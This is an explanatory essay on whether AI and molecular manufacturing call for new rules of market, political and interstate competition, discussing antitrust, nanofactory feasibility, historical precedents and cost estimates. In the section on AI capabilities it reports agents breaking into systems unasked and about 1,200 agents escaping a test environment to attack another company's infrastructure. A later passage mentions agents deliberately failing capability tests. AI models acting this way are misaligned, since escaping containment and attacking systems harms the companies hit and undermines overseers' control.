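# Do AI and nanotechnology require new rules for political and economic competition?

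## The question, and the two technologies it concerns

Markets, elections and rivalry between states run on rules about who may compete, by what means, and what the winner may keep. These rules depend on assumptions, such as that production needs human workers or that a factory takes years to build. Artificial intelligence and molecular manufacturing might make some of those assumptions false. Molecular manufacturing, which does not yet exist, is a proposed way of making products with machines that place molecules with atomic precision. The question is whether the rules would then have to change, and which ones, or whether existing rules would be enough if firmly applied.

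The usual example of nanotechnology in manufacturing is a factory that copies itself. Phoenix (2002), in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, described a tabletop version that might weigh two pounds and run on methanol. It would copy itself in about an hour, using less than a dollar's worth of methanol. Current law on property and competition developed in a world where building a rival factory takes a great deal of money and time.

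The AI example is a real event. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that rival companies slow down together, and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that they could discuss it. A company may slow down on its own, but agreeing with competitors to do so may violate antitrust law. Within a week, subscribers had sued four of the companies, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google made ‘illegal’ agreement on AI slowdown*.

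### Rules of competition, and three ways to change them

A rule of competition is a law, treaty or settled norm that determines who may compete, by what means, and what the winner may keep. In markets, property law settles what the winner keeps, contract law enforces agreements, and antitrust law limits what rivals may agree to. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* illustrates antitrust law with four carmakers. Each may decide to add a safety feature before the next model, but they may not agree among themselves not to build a faster car for some years. Phoenix adds that companies must compete but may not use force, a rule so familiar that people rarely state it.

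In domestic politics, the rules include elections, which decide who governs and oblige incumbents who lose to leave office. They also include laws that limit what a government can do to its opponents, such as the US Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army as a police force. Between states, the rules include treaties and deterrence. Deterrence is closer to a norm than a law, and under it each government refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation.

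All of these depend on supporting conditions, meaning facts about the world that must hold for a rule to produce good results. Limits on the use of force work partly because soldiers can refuse an unlawful order. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that a fully automated drone army might not refuse. Deterrence works only while neither side can arm quickly or secretly enough to escape retaliation. A supporting condition can disappear without anyone breaking or repealing the rule that depends on it, so the rule may appear intact long after it has stopped working.

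"New rules" can mean several things, which are often confused. Courts can apply an old rule to a new case, for example by treating an agreement between AI companies as they would treat one between carmakers. Legislators can adjust part of a rule, such as a tax rate, a threshold or an exemption. Amodei's waiver would be an adjustment, and US law already contains something like it. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives partial protection to some joint work between competitors. Legislators can also replace a rule, changing who may compete, how they may compete, or what they compete for. Having a public body set the pace of AI development, which competition sets now, would be a replacement.

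Writers on AI often describe their proposals as replacing existing rules when most would only adjust them. *Policy on the AI Exponential* names five policy areas that "need re-imagining", but many of its measures are familiar, such as safety testing modelled on the US aviation regulator, wage insurance, and a higher tax on capital gains. Its proposal of long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force goes further, because it would make income depend less on work. Two people can disagree about whether AI "needs new rules" and still support the same measures.

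### How molecular manufacturing would work

Ordinary chemistry mixes molecules in a liquid and lets them collide at random. Molecular manufacturing would hold a reactive molecule, bring it to a chosen spot and press until a bond forms, a process called mechanosynthesis. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) calculated how pressing affects the transfer of a hydrogen atom from a silicon surface to a molecule held opposite. At the wider of two separations, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts blocks the transfer. As the gap closes, the barrier shrinks and then vanishes, so the atom moves across even near absolute zero, without the heat that drives reactions in a flask.

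In the next stage, assembly, large numbers of these devices would make tiny parts, and other machines would join them into progressively larger ones, up to objects a person can hold. A nanofactory is a proposed desktop machine that contains the whole sequence. As the engineer Eric Drexler described it to the charity evaluator GiveWell, it would take in molecules of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon and build whatever a data file specified, much as a 3D printer does. GiveWell's 2015 review, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, reports that Drexler's book *Nanosystems* projected more than a million operations per second for each device and a build time of under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours) for a one-kilogram object.

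A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation placed one atom, meeting both of Drexler's figures at their limits would require about five million billion devices working at once. Nobody could make that many one at a time, so the devices, or factories full of them, would have to build copies of themselves.

Self-copying also explains why the idea matters so much to economists and generals. *Nanosystems* projects production systems that double their own stock in under 10,000 seconds, and Phoenix's tabletop factory doubles in about an hour. In a day, with enough feedstock and power, one factory would become about 400 at Drexler's limit and nearly 17 million at Phoenix's pace. The difference comes entirely from the doubling time, which nobody can know yet. Even the slower pace would remove construction time as a check on how fast a producer can grow.

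The nanotechnology already on sale consists of materials, such as carbon nanotubes, zeolites and silicon nanocrystals, that are useful because of their structure at a very small scale. Unlike a nanofactory, they can't be programmed to build a finished product. A nanofactory also need not involve the swarms of free-moving "assemblers" in Drexler's earlier writing, which gave rise to the fear of "grey goo", tiny machines that consume the living world to copy themselves. Drexler told GiveWell that the later proposal does not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object.

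### Can anyone build it?

Nobody has built the machines Drexler described, and scientists dispute whether anyone could. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued against Drexler in print, and a Royal Society report found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. A US National Academy of Sciences committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but held that nobody could reliably predict the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such systems might reach. GiveWell knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation.

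Supporters point to the ribosome, the structure in living cells that builds proteins from instructions in RNA. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, call it a proof of principle, though they grant that the technology may never be feasible. The ribosome does not prove that a nanofactory is possible, because ribosomes are soft and work in water. In an interview with GiveWell, the physicist Richard Jones doubted that engineers could get from such soft systems to hard ones.

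Experiments since late 2025 by CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, bear directly on the first step, placing atoms. They use a scanning tunneling microscope, which normally images a surface by passing a tiny current between the surface and a sharp tip. In the Ottawa experiments, the tip is instead a flat piece of silicon, and tall molecules standing on the sample below both image the silicon and react with it. Barrera and colleagues used this method to remove a chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

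Building structures is harder than removing atoms, but researchers made considerable progress on it in 2026. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed nine two-carbon units in the shape of an X, at four degrees above absolute zero. They also made four-carbon chains by adding carbon to units they had already placed. Building two of these chains side by side takes four transfers, which succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent of the time. In companion work, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, replaced a germanium atom in the tool molecule with carbon and shortened the molecule's legs. The new tool removed silicon atoms in all 163 attempts.

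These results make the first step look much less speculative than it did in 2015, but they are still a very long way from a factory. Multiplying the four success rates gives a correct eight-carbon structure about 70 percent of the time. Even at 97 percent per step, a hundred-step sequence would be free of errors about once in twenty tries. Longer sequences would need error correction, and Blue and colleagues report a preliminary form of it. Speed is even further off. Drexler's figure is a million operations a second, while in the carbon work the team moved the tool closer in tiny increments and took a new image after each one. The *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) lists power, control, massive parallelism and joining precise parts into larger ones among the problems still to solve.

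It would also help if other laboratories repeated the Ottawa results, because images at this scale can mislead. Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026), in *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*, recall seeing bright lines between molecules exactly where hydrogen bonds should be. Their first explanation turned out to be far from complete, because the probe had been affecting the image.

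### What AI can do, and why the two belong together

AI, by contrast, can already be examined. In December 2026 the leading systems work as AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. According to Amodei, they write most of the code at major AI companies, and there are similar gains in biology, physics, mathematics, finance and law. They also help to build their own successors, which Amodei considers the main reason progress has sped up sharply since the summer. They can break into computer systems, and have done so without being asked. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped a closed test environment at OpenAI in July 2026. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages along the way. Today's systems still fall short of advanced automation, meaning AI and robots that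 can do most work, including research and management, without human workers.

Writers discuss the two technologies together partly because both threaten the same conditions that existing rules of competition depend on. A nanofactory and a robot factory run by AI could both make more of themselves with little human labor. Either could end employers' need for workers, with much the same effect on those workers.

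The other reason is that AI could speed the engineering of molecular manufacturing, and there is now a little evidence on this. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, had AI agents prepare a microscope tip, which can take an expert hours of trial and error. After a short apprenticeship under a human operator, one agent repaired a deliberately spoiled tip in 71 minutes with no further help. Another, using a different company's model, succeeded in 116 minutes even though the motor that moves the tip had jammed, which the researchers had told it about. The agents did worse when faults were hidden from them. One never worked out that its tip was bent, though the human expert who took over could not get a full image either. Another could not find a clean patch of surface until a person turned the sample holder,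 which software could not do.

So AI agents can already do some of the skilled work in this kind of laboratory, which might let a group run more instruments for longer. That would help with the slow work of testing tools and reactions. It would not address the harder problem of getting from one microscope to millions of billions of devices, and nobody knows whether AI can help much with that. Nanotechnology could also help AI, since Drexler's projections include computers far more efficient than today's, which would make AI cheaper to run.

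### From *Engines of Creation* to the policy papers of 2026

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* brought molecular manufacturing to public attention in 1986, and his *Nanosystems* set out the engineering in 1992. In a 2002 paper typical of the early policy debate, Phoenix rejected a ban on research as unworkable because some country would continue the work. Phoenix also argued that no single kind of organization could manage the technology, and that it would require police bodies, companies and networks that share designs freely, each with its own code of conduct.

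By then researchers were losing interest in molecular manufacturing. Umbrello and Baum write that the prospect of it had been central to establishing nanotechnology as a field, but that scientists came to play it down in favor of things they could make sooner. The 2015 US budget gave more than $1.5 billion to the National Nanotechnology Initiative but, according to GiveWell, funded no focused program on molecular manufacturing. When Umbrello and Baum surveyed the literature on the technology's effects in 2018, most of it was over ten years old.

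AI revived the argument. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in AI development. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models. In 2025 Anthropic backed laws that require AI developers to disclose their safety procedures. In January 2026 Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that he doubted social and political systems were mature enough for the power they were about to receive, and by June he was asking for binding rules. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, signed a letter that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing down together. The September proposal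 followed, and in November Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

Much of the recent case for new rules therefore comes from people who run or work for the companies the rules would govern. They know the technology better than most, and they also have a great deal to gain or lose from the rules. Mistral, a French competitor, has accused some established companies of taking the opportunity to push for regulation that favors them.

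## What would show that a new rule is needed

People who ask for new rules often stand to gain from them. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but not a reason to reject them. Most of the arguments have the same form:

1. A rule of competition gives good results only while some supporting condition holds.
2. A new technology removes that condition.
3. Courts and legislators can't make up for the loss by applying the old rule to the new case, or by adjusting it.
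4. So a new rule is needed.

Even strong evidence that AI is powerful supports only step 2. The other steps can still fail if the technology does everything its supporters expect.

Showing that a rule depends on a condition requires explaining how the condition helps the rule work and, ideally, finding a place where the condition was missing and the rule gave bad results. This is difficult because most rules depend on several conditions. Elections may depend on rulers needing taxpayers and soldiers, but they also depend on courts, a free press and politicians' habit of leaving office when they lose. Losing one of these might weaken elections without ending them.

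Whether the technology removes the condition is a question of fact. Removing a condition is different from weakening it, though people often confuse the two. If a machine halves the number of workers a factory needs, the owner still needs workers. Nobody has built a nanofactory, so any claim about molecular manufacturing has to depend on someone building one. Researchers can partly check the claim for AI now, but a system that does a job well in a test may still be years away from doing it in most firms.

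The claim that old rules can't cope is usually the hardest to establish, because the fair comparison is with the best version of the old rules, firmly enforced. Stock markets show how the claim can fail. Trading rules assumed that people had time to notice an error before it spread, and automated trading took much of that time away. The Dow Jones index was down about 9 percent at one point on 6 May 2010, and it regained much of the loss within half an hour. Regulators already had circuit breakers, which pause trading across the whole market. Extending them to individual shares gave people back some time to think.

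Even when an old rule has clearly failed, a particular replacement may not work, because it too depends on supporting conditions. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discuss the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments could enforce these at least partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and it is hard to build one without it. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI. The main techniques are public, and they estimate that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best. They think export controls on advanced chips would add only a few months' delay. If they are right, a treaty that copied the nuclear rules could fail even if the world badly needed one.

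### The internet, the railways and the bomb

In *New Rules for the New Economy* (1998), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that networks had overturned old assumptions, so that value came from abundance instead of scarcity and a firm might do well by giving its product away. A year later, in *Information Rules*, the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian held that economic laws had not changed. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, a network is worth more to each user as others join, and customers find it expensive to switch. These features mattered enormously online, but economists already had the tools to analyze them.

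In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that people ridiculed the "new economy" after the crash, but that the internet did bring real changes. Shapiro and Varian had used ordinary economic theory to separate the plausible claims from the hype, and Hanson hoped economists could do the same for nanotechnology.

Shapiro and Varian's point is about economic regularities, so it doesn't settle whether the rules people make for competition should change. Supply and demand can work as before while a market gives results that nobody wants. In the internet's case, much of the law did carry over. In 2001 a US appeals court found under the Sherman Act of 1890 that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in operating systems.

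The Sherman Act was itself once a new rule, and the argument for it fits the four steps fairly well. Before the railways, transport costs kept most markets local, so a group of firms that fixed prices could usually exploit only one district. Courts refused to enforce such agreements but generally didn't punish them. Railways joined the local markets, and in 1882 the owners of Standard Oil placed companies in several states under one board of trustees. State law could not easily reach businesses that operated across state borders. In 1886 the Supreme Court held that states could not regulate railway rates for interstate journeys, and Congress created a federal railway regulator the next year. After Ohio's highest court ordered Standard's Ohio company out of the trust in 1892, the business eventually regrouped under New Jersey law, which allowed one company to own others.

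Even this case is not clear-cut. Kerosene became cheaper while Standard Oil was taking over the refining business, so historians still argue about how much the trust hurt its customers. The Sherman Act also took its central phrase, "restraint of trade", from the old common law, so it was partly an adjustment to existing law. The Supreme Court did not order the breakup of Standard Oil until 1911, 21 years after Congress passed the Act.

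Nuclear weapons removed a condition more completely than the railways did. Before 1945 a great power could hope to win a major war and come out ahead. Once the United States and the Soviet Union each had weapons that could survive a first strike and hit back, neither could reasonably expect to. The United States made the first proposal for a new rule in 1946, offering to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. Governments came to rely instead on deterrence, which no legislature adopted, and a series of narrower treaties. In 1972 the two powers used one of these treaties to protect the condition that deterrence needed, by limiting their own missile defenses so that each would stay open to retaliation.

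The ban on aggressive war in the United Nations Charter, which governments signed three weeks before the first nuclear test, also survived. Fear of nuclear war probably made the great powers more careful to avoid fighting each other directly. So a technology can strengthen one rule while it ruins another. It is hard to know how much of the peace since then came from deterrence and how much from luck, because there is only one case to study.

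### The law of the horse

Lawyers had a similar dispute when the internet arrived. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference on internet law that the subject made about as much sense as a law of the horse. Courts hear many cases about people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them, but a student would understand the law better by studying property, contracts and injuries in general than by reading only those cases. Easterbrook therefore advised lawyers to develop sound law on intellectual property and then apply it to computer networks. Computers had made copying cheaper, but so had the printing press and the photocopier. Cheaper copying might call for more prosecutors, he argued, but "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance."

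Easterbrook supported some new law. He wanted property rights in internet domain names, which people were claiming first-come, first-served, and standard terms that software could use to negotiate payment for copies. But he distrusted detailed legislation for a technology that lawyers barely understood, especially when interest groups influenced it, and pointed to the special provision for agricultural fairs in US copyright law.

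In *The Law of the Horse* (1999), a draft law review article, the law professor Lawrence Lessig answered with a case in which more than cost had changed. Shops can refuse to sell pornography to children because a shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child. Both the law and the social disapproval that supports it depend on this. Lessig pointed out that they would be much less effective online, where a website's operator can't see the visitors. In 1997 the Supreme Court had struck down Congress's attempt to keep such material from minors on the internet, and Lessig attributed the ruling to the cost of telling adults from children there.

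Lessig argued that four things constrain behavior: law, social norms, prices and what he called architecture, meaning the physical world or, online, the software. When a change in architecture undermines a law, legislators can change the law or order a change in the architecture. In Lessig's example, a browser could signal that its user is a minor without revealing anything else.

The four-step argument tends to leave out this option of keeping the rule and restoring the condition, which has its own dangers. Lessig contrasted the browser signal with digital certificates that might carry a user's name, age and citizenship. Those would also keep children out, but they would let governments control much else. Because people tend to take the limits built into software as facts of nature, a government could impose rules this way without voters noticing who had made them. Restoring the condition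 took 28 years, until the Supreme Court in 2025 upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic sites check ages.

Easterbrook and Lessig disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both wanted to preserve the purposes of existing law. The weak point in Easterbrook's test is that a cost can fall far enough to remove a condition. With Phoenix's self-copying factory, the fall in cost would literally be movement along a continuum, but it would also remove the expense that now limits who can build a rival factory.

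### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) makes the strongest recent case for continuity. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to change a great deal, but over decades, because a better model has to become a useful product and then people and organizations have to rearrange their work around it. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, productivity statistics still showed no gain from electricity. The gains came only after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Self-driving cars took over two decades because each stage had to be safe enough to allow the next, whereas a game-playing program could master chess in hours by practicing against itself.

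If this is right, conditions such as employers' need for workers will fade slowly, and institutions will have time to adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they added that their predictions don't depend on AI progress stalling. The bottlenecks are in hospitals, courts and firms, so an AI system can't remove them by improving its own design.

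The economic evidence so far mostly supports Kapoor and Narayanan. Their 2026 essay cites the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that growth has been average, unemployment is below five percent, and employment and wages have risen even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable. But people who expect a sudden change don't expect it to have happened yet, so calm labor markets in 2026 fit both views. The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and that the resulting models will make such bottlenecks irrelevant. Better evidence would come from seeing whether a much more capable system gets through a bottleneck faster than earlier technologies did.

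Software is the closest example of such a case. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor judged AI's effect on real software engineering to be modest, and by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. That is much faster than electrification. Their theory would also allow this speed in an industry where mistakes often do little harm and a program can be tested immediately, so software is weaker evidence about hospitals or courts.

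Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker on security, as they acknowledge. Slow adoption by firms does not protect anyone from an attacker, who can use a new model the day it comes out. Here they rely on defenders having the same tools and better access to their own systems, and on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. The case for continuity is also compatible with some new laws. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, pointed out that it doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts.

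By November 2026 the emphasis had shifted. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, kept the central claim that human and organizational change will set the pace, and still made resilience the main defense. But they now called for "dramatic institutional change" and criticized people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed. They also gave much more attention to AI automating AI research. They planned regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

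The reforms Narayanan and Kapoor now want are mostly consistent with their 2025 argument against drastic intervention. They opposed restrictions on who may have powerful AI, and these reforms are meant to remove obstacles to AI's benefits. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for instance, clinical trials will hold up more drugs, and Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether testing could safely go faster. This argument for new rules differs from the four-step one because the trial rules still protect patients as well as they ever did, but delay now does more harm.

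Some writers doubt that precedents are much use. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) attributes AI's risks to interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure, and contrasts this with arms control and export controls, which dealt with separate technologies and actors. The contrast is fair for weapons treaties, but antitrust and banking law have long dealt with interactions. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a draft by social scientists from Stanford, MIT and other universities, describes a world moving "out of historical sample" because AI is changing so fast and so widely. If so, the slow spread of electricity is weak evidence for continuity, and the Sherman Act and the atomic bomb are equally weak evidence that new rules will be needed.

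### Too early or too late

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, governments can still change how it develops, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

The usual example of acting too early is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed requiring backdoors for government access, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about subtler mistakes. For instance, a law that labels all of insurance "high-risk" may treat software that reads scanned forms like software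 that decides claims. They also expect licensing to leave fewer companies building powerful models. More products would then share the same flaws, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Licensing can therefore create the entrenched interests that early action was meant to prevent.

Early rules can also help. Narayanan and Kapoor think a 2000 US law that made electronic signatures valid helped online commerce grow, and that the aviation regulator's 2016 rules for small drones did the same for drones.

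Online privacy shows the harm done by waiting to make new rules. By 1999 businesses were tracking what people looked at online, and Lessig saw little hope in self-regulation because the companies had far more money and influence than the privacy groups. *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed*, a 2026 Social Europe article, describes a much larger example from the Industrial Revolution, when wages lagged behind productivity for decades until labor laws, education and social insurance spread the gains. A society can eventually correct such a delay, but the workers who lived through it were not compensated.

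Which mistake is worse depends largely on how fast the supporting condition disappears and whether anyone could restore it. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, we can wait a few years with little harm and learn a lot. If a producer could double its factories every few hours, there might be too little time to act between the first clear evidence and the outcome. But people can use a frightening enough forecast to justify almost any restriction, so speed alone can't show that a new rule is needed.

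Easterbrook preferred to respond to uncertainty by starting with rules that are easy to reverse. For example, he would have given authors control over electronic distribution, because an author who wants free distribution can allow it. If the law removed that right, authors could not get it back through contracts with strangers. *Radical Optionality*, a policy proposal for the possibility of transformative AI within ten years, recommends preparing governments to respond competently to many scenarios instead of relying on one prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor support much of the same preparation, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

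The agreement does not extend to every policy. Making powerful models freely available would help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could be disastrous if some future model is uncontrollable. For choices like this, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest requiring a stronger justification when a measure acts on predicted harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. By that standard, a licensing system for AI models would need very strong evidence, even if a legislature passed it. The antitrust waiver that Amodei asked for also rests on a prediction, but it would need less evidence because it would permit companies to do something rather than forbid it.

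Legislators could also pass a rule now that takes effect only after a specified event, such as AI agents passing an agreed test of open-ended research. They would then avoid restricting anyone based on a forecast alone, and they would not have to write the law in a crisis. Such a test would work only if it measured the ability the rule is meant to address, and if companies could not easily make their agents fail on purpose.

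## How cheap automated manufacturing would change markets

Molecular manufacturing could change markets enormously or hardly at all, depending on how much of it proves practical. Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, written for a US government workshop in 2003, distinguishes these possibilities. Each scenario adds an assumption to the previous one, so it is less likely but would have larger effects.

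### From precise atoms to idle factories

The mildest scenario assumes only atomic precision, meaning that manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them. This might bring cheaper computers and sensors or tiny medical implants, but firms would still have to pay for factories, workers and trucks, and would compete much as they do now.

Hanson assumes that general plants, which make many kinds of goods from a few kinds of input, will replace most specialized factories. General-purpose computers displaced most special-purpose signal processors in the same way. The specialized devices were faster and used less energy, but computers got cheaper as companies made more of them, and writing a program was usually easier than designing a new device. General plants would reduce the costs of planning production and retooling for a new product, but labor, materials, energy and transport would still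 cost money. Generality is a matter of degree, so a "general" plant might make only mattresses.

With local production, small general-purpose plants in or near people's homes would do most of the manufacturing. They would have to run almost without human help, even when something broke. The costs of factory labor and shipping finished goods would mostly disappear, but prices would still have to cover energy, materials, waste disposal, plant rental, design, marketing and regulation.

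3D printing gives a partial test of whether flexible machines move production closer to customers. In the mid-2000s, hearing-aid makers switched almost entirely to printing in under 500 days. Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta (2019), in *Is 3D Printing a Threat to Global Trade?*, compared trade in hearing aids with trade in similar high-tech products before and after the switch. They estimated that printing raised hearing-aid trade by 58 percent over nearly a decade. In the 2022 journal version, they put the rise in exports at roughly 80 percent and found no evidence that production had moved closer to customers. Printing had made hearing aids better and cheaper, so people bought more, but making them still took expensive equipment and skilled technicians. Hearing aids are also light, and among 35 other partly printed products, the increase in trade was smaller for heavier goods and might reverse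 for bulky ones. A home factory that needed no technicians could have a very different effect.

In Hanson's over-capacity scenario, local manufacturing plants become so fast and cheap that they usually sit idle, as home computers do. Running one for another hour therefore adds almost no capital cost. Each extra item still needs materials and energy, but most of the total cost comes from design, marketing and regulatory approval, which sellers must pay for however few copies they sell.

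The most radical assumption is that a plant can copy itself in much less than a year. Hanson thinks such a machine would be very hard to design, and treats it as one possible route to over-capacity. If factory time is already nearly free, self-copying won't make everyday goods much cheaper. It mainly affects how suddenly prices fall, and therefore how large an advantage the first owner might gain.

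### Goods that behave like software

Suppose designing a chair costs $200,000 and the materials and energy for each copy cost $5. If anyone may copy the design file, competing sellers will push the price down to about $5, and the designer will never recover the $200,000. If the designer has an exclusive right to the file and charges $25, ten thousand sales will cover the design cost. But then a customer who would have paid $15 goes without a chair that costs $5 to make. Software, music and medicines already have this problem. Patents and copyright are a compromise that lets the creator charge more for a limited time. Cheap automated manufacturing would spread the problem to furniture, clothes and most other consumer goods.

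Sellers could recover more of their costs by bundling designs. Suppose Ann would pay $80 for access to a collection of furniture designs and $20 for a collection of clothing designs, and Ben would pay the reverse. Selling the collections separately at $80 each brings in $160. Selling them as a $100 bundle attracts both customers and brings in $200. This works only when copies are cheap and customers have different tastes. If it cost $30 to supply each collection to each customer, the bundle would earn $80 in profit, compared with $100 from separate sales. If Ann valued both collections at $80 and Ben valued both at $20, bundling would bring in no extra revenue.

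Hanson therefore imagines people spending most of their income on a few "lifestyle packages", each letting them make a wide range of clothes, furniture, food and cars at the local plant. The sellers of designs would have to coordinate or merge, and stop customers from sharing designs across packages. Recorded music has since gone through something similar. US revenue fell by more than half between 1999 and 2014, as people shared files and stopped buying albums. Companies moved to selling subscriptions to enormous catalogues, under broadly the same copyright law, and largely because of those subscriptions, revenue has since passed its old peak, before adjusting for inflation.

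Ownership of standards may be a harder problem. Customers would want the plant that could make the most designs, and designers would write for the plant with the most customers. Hanson expects that a company owning the standard would hold a commanding position in the economy, as Intel and Microsoft did in personal computers. Antitrust law already covers this kind of power, as the American case against Microsoft showed. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give rivals the information they needed to make their server software work with Windows. But the court ruling that upheld the order came almost nine years after the first complaint. If factories were spreading quickly, a company could entrench itself in that time.

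### What a kilogram would cost

Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, estimated what goods would cost if almost every household in a rich country owned a nanofactory. The imagined machine weighs ten kilograms and sells for $4,400, about the price of a high-end refrigerator at the time. It makes one kilogram of goods an hour, runs half the time and lasts ten years:

- Output: 1 kg an hour × 8,760 hours a year × 10 years × ½ ≈ 44,000 kg
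- Cost of the machine: $4,400 ÷ 44,000 kg = $0.10 per kg
- Taxes, fees, financing and payments for designs: at least $0.20 per kg

This gives a minimum of $0.30 per kilogram even if materials and energy are free. Feedstock gas delivered at $0.70 a kilogram brings the total to about $1. At the time, bread and meat cost $3 to $5 a kilogram, a good pair of shoes about $100, and a good laptop about $1,000. Freitas concluded that prices might fall about fivefold for nondurable goods such as food, and about a hundredfold for durable goods, over a twenty-year introduction.

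The feedstock price is the weakest figure here. Theoretical studies often assume that the machine would use acetylene, which sold for about $18 a kilogram because the law required special tanks to transport it safely. Other elements cost more. Silicon, supplied as a gas, cost $110 a kilogram, so making a product with one percent silicon would add $1.10 per kilogram to the feedstock cost. Freitas mentions these extra costs but leaves them out of the $1 estimate. Mass demand might lower them. If it didn't, bread made by the machine at home could cost more than bread from a shop, though a laptop made the same way would still be very cheap.

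Even with these price falls, Freitas expects little effect on the overall price level. Services made up 58 percent of US consumer spending in 2005. If their prices kept rising by 4 percent a year while goods became cheaper, overall inflation would slow to 1.4 percent a year, and services would end up as more than 95 percent of spending. But if every household got a nanofactory within a year, which Freitas considers unrealistic, prices would fall by about a third, roughly as far as they fell in the Great Depression. Loans would then be a serious problem, because people would owe the same number of dollars while many earned fewer. Freitas thinks the government could offset the fall by creating money and giving each person about $11,600.

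The calmer forecast depends on services staying expensive because people provide them. Freitas acknowledges that cheap robots could make the price of services fall as much as the price of goods. That possibility was a side issue in 2006, but it is much harder to dismiss now that AI agents do a lot of office work.

### Who may copy the factory

The $4,400 price has little to do with production cost, since one nanofactory could make another for about $10 at $1 a kilogram. Freitas assumes that laws and built-in locks would prevent owners from making copies. Otherwise the first customers could supply everyone else, and companies would have little reason to pay for the research. Governments would also have safety reasons to ban copying. Freitas compares the problem with farming, where crops reproduce themselves and agricultural companies survive partly by selling new seed each season.

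Existing patent law can already support this kind of ban. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that a farmer who had bought patented soybeans could not grow further generations from them without permission from Monsanto, the patent holder. The Court limited its ruling to the case before it, but its reasoning would apply quite well to a nanofactory. However, patents generally expire 20 years after the application, so a permanent ban would need another legal basis.

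If owners could copy the machine freely, its cost per kilogram of output would fall from $0.10 to about $0.0002. Most of the other $0.20 is taxes, fees and payments for designs, which also depend on law. Rules, rather than physical scarcity, therefore account for nearly all of the $0.30 floor.

The ban would make little difference to a household that could afford the machine, since it adds only about ten cents to goods that cost a dollar a kilogram. It would matter far more to people who could not raise $4,400 and would go without a machine that costs $10 to make. The manufacturer would get the $4,390 difference, but would spend some of it on advertising, insurance, customer support and lawyers.

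Governments have other ways to reward an inventor. In 1839 France gave Louis Daguerre a pension and released the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, for public use. A government could buy out a nanofactory patent in the same way if it judged free copying to be safe.

### Would trade and wage labor fade?

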